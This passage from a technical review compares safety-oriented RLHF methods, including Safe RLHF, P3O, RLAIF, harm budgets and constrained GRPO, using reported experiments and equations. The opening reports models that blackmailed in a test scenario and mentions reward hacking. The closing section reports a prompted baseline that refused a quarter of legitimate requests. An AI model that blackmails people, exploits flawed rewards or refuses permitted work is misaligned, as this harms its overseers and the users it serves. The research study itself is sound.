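In another dataset, users faced the dilemmas and Claude advised them in line with its constitution. This dataset was much less like the test, yet only three million tokens of it reduced the rate to about 1%. It also gave the best results on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each reply with the relevant part of the constitution in view, a step that resembles the revision stage of Constitutional AI. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

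Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In one test, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The researchers tried using the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training as a judge to select good examples, but this worked even worse than a simple filter for good behaviour. They think the preference model had a poor sense of how an AI should act in these situations. They don't claim that teaching principles would stop a model from exploiting faulty rewards.

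### Human labellers have biases too

Human judgement isn't a neutral standard for measuring these faults. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, length also affects human preferences, and accounting for it substantially changes model rankings in large public votes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined reward models' biases towards length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and traced them to patterns in the training data.

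People also disagree with one another. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two researchers judged the same 200 comparisons and agreed on 78%, and each agreed with GPT-5-nano on about 75%. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, which more labels can average out, but some reflects different values, and averaging then favours the majority of the people hired.

When many people label the data, one person's quirks affect only some of the labels, whereas a single AI judge's quirks affect all of them. But using many annotators doesn't remove the biases they share, as with the canned refusals of Anthropic's early RLHF models, and nobody has to write those biases down.

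## Can the three methods be combined or compared directly?

Ranking Safe RLHF, P3O and RLAIF would be misleading, because they change different parts of training and one system can use all three. Their main results also measure different things. Safe RLHF reduced harmful answers, P3O achieved a higher reward at a given KL distance, and RLAIF performed as well as training with human labels.

### A system that uses all three

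A combined system could repeat these steps:

1. The policy writes two answers to each prompt.
2. An AI labeller scores each answer for helpfulness, $R$, and separately for harm, $C$.
3. The training code combines the two differences and makes a pairwise update.
4. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises if the average cost of the batch is above the limit and falls if it is below.

Before clipping, the update for one pair would be

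$$g = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(R_1-R_2)-\lambda\,(C_1-C_2)}{1+\lambda}-\beta\,(k_1-k_2)\right]\nabla\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)},$$

where $k_i$ is the log-ratio of answer $i$'s probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. As in Safe RLHF, the KL penalty doesn't depend on $\lambda$.

Part of this system already exists in HC-RLHF, the method with a statistical test of average harm. Chittepu and colleagues trained it using RLOO with two answers per prompt, which has the same gradient as P3O before clipping. They used human labels and trained separate reward and cost models.

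### The update is relative, but the limit is absolute

Pairwise PPO compares two answers, which cancels any amount common to both scores, while Safe RLHF needs a fixed zero for its limit on harm. These requirements are compatible because the comparison is used to update the policy and the limit is used to update $\lambda$, the weight on harm. Suppose answer 1 is more helpful than answer 2 by one point and more harmful by three. Ignoring the KL penalty, the policy update favours answer 1 when $\lambda$ is below 1/3 and answer 2 when it is above. Adding a constant to both costs doesn't change that threshold, but it does change the next update to $\lambda$. The table assumes that every pair in the batch has these same differences and that the limit on average cost is zero.

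| Costs of the two answers | Difference | Average | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1 | 3 | 0.5 | Rises slowly |
| 6 and 3 | 3 | 4.5 | Rises quickly |
| −2 and −5 | 3 | −3.5 | Falls |

The pairwise update can therefore use cost differences while the multiplier uses the absolute average cost. The cost scores still need a meaningful zero. Dai and colleagues set it with safety labels, because harm comparisons alone don't determine it.

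A judge that only compares answers can't measure their average harm. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), an AI judge compares every pair of attempts at a task, and each attempt earns 1 point for a win and 0.5 for a tie. Four attempts always share six points, so their average reward is 1.5 whether all four are safe or all four are harmful. These rewards work well for ranking attempts, but a harm limit would need a separate absolute score.

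Some stricter limits also make the policy update depend on where the cost model places zero. RePO counts only costs above zero, so costs of 2 and −1 become 2 and 0, and the difference between them shrinks from 3 to 2. If the cost model scored both answers four points higher, the difference would stay at 3. HC-RLHF has a subtler version of this problem because it penalizes the standard deviation of costs. This penalty multiplies the difference $C_1-C_2$ by a factor proportional to $C_1+C_2-2\bar{C}$, where $\bar{C}$ is the average cost over all prompts. Adding an arbitrary offset to both costs on one prompt changes that factor, and HC-RLHF's cost model learns from comparisons that don't determine such offsets.

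The most direct test of the zero point comes from Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, which trains a model that reads images and text. The system sets a "budget" for harm, such as helping with at most 10% of harmful requests, and another for refusing legitimate ones. An AI scorer estimates the probability that each answer breaks the rule. If the scorer's average is too high by $b$ and the budget is $\varepsilon$, a multiplier that settles between its minimum and maximum holds the true rate at

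$$h = \varepsilon - b.$$

One scorer, a frozen four-billion-parameter model, overstated the refusal rate by 0.16. Meeting the budget of 0.10 therefore required an actual refusal rate of −0.06. Because no policy can reach a negative rate, the multiplier kept penalising refusals even though the model refused only about 2% of legitimate requests.

Han then distorted the probabilities from a second scorer, Jev, without changing the ranking of the answers. Cubing them, which turns 0.5 into 0.125, made the policy appear to meet the harm budget. The multiplier fell to zero, and the model gave harmful answers to 12.2% of test prompts, no better than without a budget. Raising the probabilities to the power 0.3 instead drove both multipliers to their maximum.

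A small set of labelled answers can correct the scores. About 200 per question reduced the first scorer's bias to around 0.01. Han corrects the penalty and the multiplier this way but not the base reward, because the correction gives some different answers the same score, which would erase useful distinctions between them.

### GRPO can cancel the multiplier

Standard GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which can remove the effect of the multiplier $\lambda$. On harmful prompts, Han uses the probability of harm, $p$, as the cost and $1-p$ as the base reward. With uncorrected scores, the penalised reward is $1-(1+\lambda)p$. Raising $\lambda$ scales the differences between the answers' rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages don't change.

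Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analysed the more general case, in which reward and cost differ. In this case, raising one multiplier also changes the weight on the reward and on every other constraint, because they all share one standard deviation. Girgis and colleagues instead standardise the reward and each cost separately before combining them. In experiments with a gridworld, simulated driving and mathematics, this kept the policy closer to its constraint limits.

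With only two answers, however, standardising the helpfulness and harmfulness scores separately discards the size of each difference, as in two-sample GRPO. If one answer is both more helpful and more harmful, its combined advantage is always $1-\lambda$. Training would therefore favour the more helpful answer in every such pair when $\lambda$ is below 1, and the less harmful one when $\lambda$ is above 1. A pairwise system should leave the differences unscaled, as P3O and RLOO do.

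### Systems trained with an AI judge and a limit

*HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge for both the reward and the constraint. The reward is usefulness to the user, and the constraint is obedience to the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores each answer from 0 to 1 in two separate calls, because a judge asked about both at once tends to mix them up. The policy update follows GRPO, with the two scores standardised separately, and the constraint's multiplier rises when average obedience falls below 0.7.

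On the hardest test prompts, where the user's request conflicted with the system prompt, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 0.60 to 0.70 on obedience and from 0.27 to 0.72 on usefulness. A smaller Llama model improved from 0.61 to 0.70 on obedience and from 0.35 to 0.56 on usefulness. When Chen and colleagues trained the Llama model for obedience alone, its obedience reached 0.85, but its usefulness fell to 0.21. The constraint therefore kept obedience near the threshold while usefulness improved. As in Safe RLHF, the constraint applies only to the average, in this case average obedience. DeepSeek-V3.2 both supplied the training scores and judged the main test, although other AI judges gave consistent results.

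Han's system comes closest to combining all three methods. It uses AI scores for reward and cost, limits harm, and samples four answers to each prompt. One version subtracts the average reward of the four answers from each answer's reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. Apart from clipping and constant factors, this is the same as averaging the pairwise update over the six possible pairs of answers.

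The table shows the share of 1,037 adversarial test prompts that led to a harmful answer. All the runs used the same two-billion-parameter policy, prompts and scorer, and each figure is the average of three runs.

| How the update scales the scores | No budget | Budget, raw scores | Budget, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences left unscaled | 13.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| Reward and cost standardised separately | 8.9% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
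| Combined reward standardised (standard GRPO) | 8.9% | – | 10.2% |

Correcting the scores roughly halved the harm rate in the unscaled version and cut it by more than a third with separate standardisation. The budget gave no benefit under standard GRPO, as expected from the algebra. Harm also fell on HADES, a set of image-based attacks not used in training, from 28.9% under standard GRPO to 12.8% with separate standardisation and corrected scores.

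The same AI judge evaluated the answers and supplied the labels for the correction. That could favour the corrected runs, but labels from a different model gave a similar result (6.6% instead of 6.1% in the unscaled version), and a human annotator who checked 200 answers agreed closely with the judge. The task is simpler than Safe RLHF's, though, because each training prompt is already marked as harmful or benign and the reward for a harmful prompt doesn't include helpfulness. Training therefore never involves a trade-off between a helpful but harmful answer and a safe but useless one.

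### What each method needs in practice

The table shows how many networks must run during reinforcement learning. The networks being trained use the most memory, because the optimiser stores extra numbers for every weight it adjusts.

| Method | Labels | Networks | Of which trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF with PPO | One human verdict per pair | 4: policy, reference, reward model, value model | 2 |
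| Safe RLHF | Two human verdicts per pair and a safety label per answer | 6: the same four, plus a cost model and a second value model | 3 |
| P3O | One human verdict per pair | 3: policy, reference, reward model | 1 |
| RLAIF with PPO | AI verdicts, collected before training | 4, as for PPO | 2 |
| d-RLAIF with a value model | An AI rating of every new answer | 4: policy, reference, judge, value model | 2 |
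| Combined, with trained reward and cost models | Human or AI comparisons, plus safety labels | 4: policy, reference, reward model, cost model | 1 |
| Combined, with one AI judge | Two AI ratings of every new answer, plus a few hundred labels to set the zero | 3: policy, reference, judge | 1 |

If each prediction has its own network, Safe RLHF uses two value models, one for reward and one for cost. The pairwise update removes both, so it saves more memory in Safe RLHF than in standard RLHF, which has only one value model.

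A judge counts as one network, but it may be much larger than the policy or run on another company's servers. Chen and colleagues list the amount of computation their judge requires as a limitation and suggest training smaller models to imitate it.

### How much does the method matter?

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested several parts of preference training separately. Better preference data made the largest difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Switching from DPO to PPO improved results by at most 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. Larger reward models helped in mathematics but had little effect elsewhere.

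Han's experiments are a more recent controlled comparison, but they cover only safety and a small model. Method and reward quality mattered about equally. With raw scores, changing how the update scaled the reward and cost lowered harm from 11.9% to 7.6%. Keeping the unscaled update but replacing the first scorer with Jev lowered it to 7.5%. After the zero point was corrected, the two scorers gave almost the same result, 6.1% and 5.8%, so most of the difference between them came from the zero point rather than how well they ranked answers.

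The effect of the method is harder to interpret because separate standardisation moved the policy about twice as far from its reference model, in KL distance, as the unscaled update did. Some of the advantage of separate standardisation may come from this larger movement.

The same experiments help explain why an adaptive multiplier beat every fixed weight in the original Safe RLHF tests. In one run with Jev, the multiplier peaked at 2.0 and settled at 1.4, and 7.6% of test answers were harmful. A fixed weight of 2 gave 8.1%, and one of 1.42 gave 12.0%. The multiplier's final value was therefore a poor choice for a fixed weight. These were single runs of only 80 steps, and longer runs might narrow the gap.

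### A fair test

A fair test would vary the three components separately. One design would train eight systems, covering every combination of human or AI labels, PPO or P3O, and an adaptive harm limit or a well-tuned fixed weight on the same cost model. Comparing systems that differ in only one component would show what each component adds, and whether its benefit depends on another, as the benefit of corrected scores did in Han's tests.

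All eight training runs should start from the same SFT model and use the same prompts. Human and AI labellers should judge the same pairs of answers, with the same instructions. Using equal numbers of human and AI labels would test label quality, and spending the same amount on each kind would test value for money. At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated, one human label costs as much as about eleven AI labels.

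Each system should also get the same total compute for generation, scoring and tuning. Counting only gradient steps would leave out the compute needed to generate P3O's second answer or run a large judge. Evaluators should compare the policies at several fixed KL distances. Wu and colleagues did this for reward, but not for GPT-4's verdicts.

Repeated training runs are essential because a single run can be misleading. With Jev's uncorrected scores, the same harm budget lowered Han's harm rate by 4.6 points in one run, 5.7 in another and only 0.2 in a third.

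The final judges should be people who don't know which system wrote each answer, and they should rate helpfulness and harm separately. The test would need about 2,200 comparisons, not counting ties, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 53%. At Lee and colleagues' estimated price for human labels, judging both qualities would cost about $3,000 for each pair of systems. The prompts should include ordinary requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and attacks written after training finished.

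The test also needs a baseline with no training. When Han instructed the original model to decline harmful requests, its harm rate fell to 5.0%, about the same as the best trained system. But it also refused 25% of the 100 legitimate test requests, compared with 4% for the trained system.
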